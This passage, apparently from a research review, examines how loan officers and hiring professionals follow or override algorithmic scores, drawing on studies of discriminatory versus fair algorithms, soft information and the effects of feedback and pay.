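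The lower default rate does not seem to come from stricter approval, since the amount of lending stayed the same and committees refused almost nobody. They mostly decided how much to lend. The trial suggests that scores improved the committees' judgment, but it doesn't show whether the committees corrected errors in the scores, because the bank never based lending decisions on the score alone.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

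In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals would resist a biased algorithm. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or hiring in Germany and Italy.

The researchers first collected data on 528 members of the public. For the lending task, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. For the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. Their pay depended on how much a chosen applicant repaid or how many sums that applicant completed.

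Some professionals had no algorithm. Others had a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, or a "fair" one that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic algorithm that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that professionals were no more likely to follow the fair algorithm than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the algorithm rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

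The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Those without an algorithm somewhat favored women, those with the fair algorithm favored neither gender, and those with the generic one favored men. The generic algorithm also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality.

Before making any choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they favored, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. An algorithm shifted everyone's choices somewhat, but these preferences influenced those choices by about the same amount whether the professionals had the fair algorithm, the generic one or none.

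Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic algorithm more often when it shared their preferences. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because someone who prefers men will often agree with an algorithm that favors men even if they ignore its advice.

Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money:

| Average result per chosen applicant | No algorithm | Generic algorithm | Fair algorithm |
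|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, algorithm's choices | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums completed, professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed, algorithm's choices | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without an algorithm, the professionals did no better than chance, and having one didn't help. This comparison does hold the approval rate fixed, because everyone had to choose exactly one applicant from each pair. The professionals' departures from the algorithm's advice added more errors than they corrected.

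The table probably favors the algorithms, though. The researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people whom the professionals had to choose between. The professionals also lacked the private information that a real banker might get from talking to a customer.

### Officers who question or override newer models

Encouraging loan officers to question an algorithm's recommendations may work better than warning them about the algorithm. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The paper, *The Power of Disagreement*, appears in *Management Science*.

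If the officers were more accurate overall, they corrected more errors than they added. But an officer who becomes suspicious of every recommendation might refuse more applicants, which would reduce visible defaults even if the officer's judgment didn't improve. Lu's result is strong evidence of better selection only if the officers approved about the same share of applicants in both conditions.

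*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, describes three ways the company has made decisions. Officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the model has made recommendations and officers have made the decisions.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used the company's loan records to estimate how much profit officers added beyond the model's recommendations. Officers added more when they used more "soft" information (facts that are hard to put into a database), and less when their interests conflicted with the company's or they faced cognitive limits. A conference *Discussion* of the study lists examples of such information from officers' written comments, including family support, business prospects and explanations for a lawsuit.

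These findings fit the earlier experiments. Soft information helped Costello's suppliers assess obscure firms, and conflicting interests hurt the American car lender. But profit records cover only loans that the company made, so corrected false positives are easier to detect from them than needless refusals.

### Whether feedback and pay explain the difference from bail

In the mid-Atlantic city, about nine in ten judges made worse release decisions than an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The trials with real loans don't establish that loan officers are better than judges at overriding scores, or that feedback and pay explain the better results in some lending studies, because none compares officers' overrides with a score at the same approval rate. In the European experiment, which fixed the number of approvals, professionals did worse than the algorithm even though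 their pay depended on the outcome.

Feedback isn't enough on its own. The American underwriters did worse than a regression even though their employer had years of repayment data, perhaps partly because the feedback came too late. For loans just below the 125 percent line, the gap in defaults between humans and the system was not clear after 18 months, but it reached about 8 percentage points after 36. An underwriter on a monthly commission would have collected it long before the loan went bad. Costello's suppliers, by contrast, could see within weeks whether a customer had paid.

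More feedback can also do harm, as it did for people predicting loan defaults in Green and Chen's online experiment.

Pay matters too, but its effect depends on what it rewards. BancaMia already paid committee members more when borrowers repaid, yet they left one in nine applications undecided until the score arrived. They received the same bonus for a loan whether they or the regional manager approved it, so they lost nothing by referring a difficult case to the manager. Commission gave the American underwriters a reason to win auctions, and they appear to have done so partly by underpricing risk.

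Private information explains the pattern at least as well. The suppliers did better than the model's other users only with firms that had little public information, and they often dealt with those customers directly. The mid-Atlantic judges had little information beyond a printed report, so even a judge with a bonus for accuracy could have added little to the score.

A lender could separate these explanations by randomly varying how quickly officers receive repayment results and whether their bonuses reward volume or repayment. It would also need to approve a small random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse. Some of those loans would lose money, but the lender would learn how many of the refusals were mistakes.
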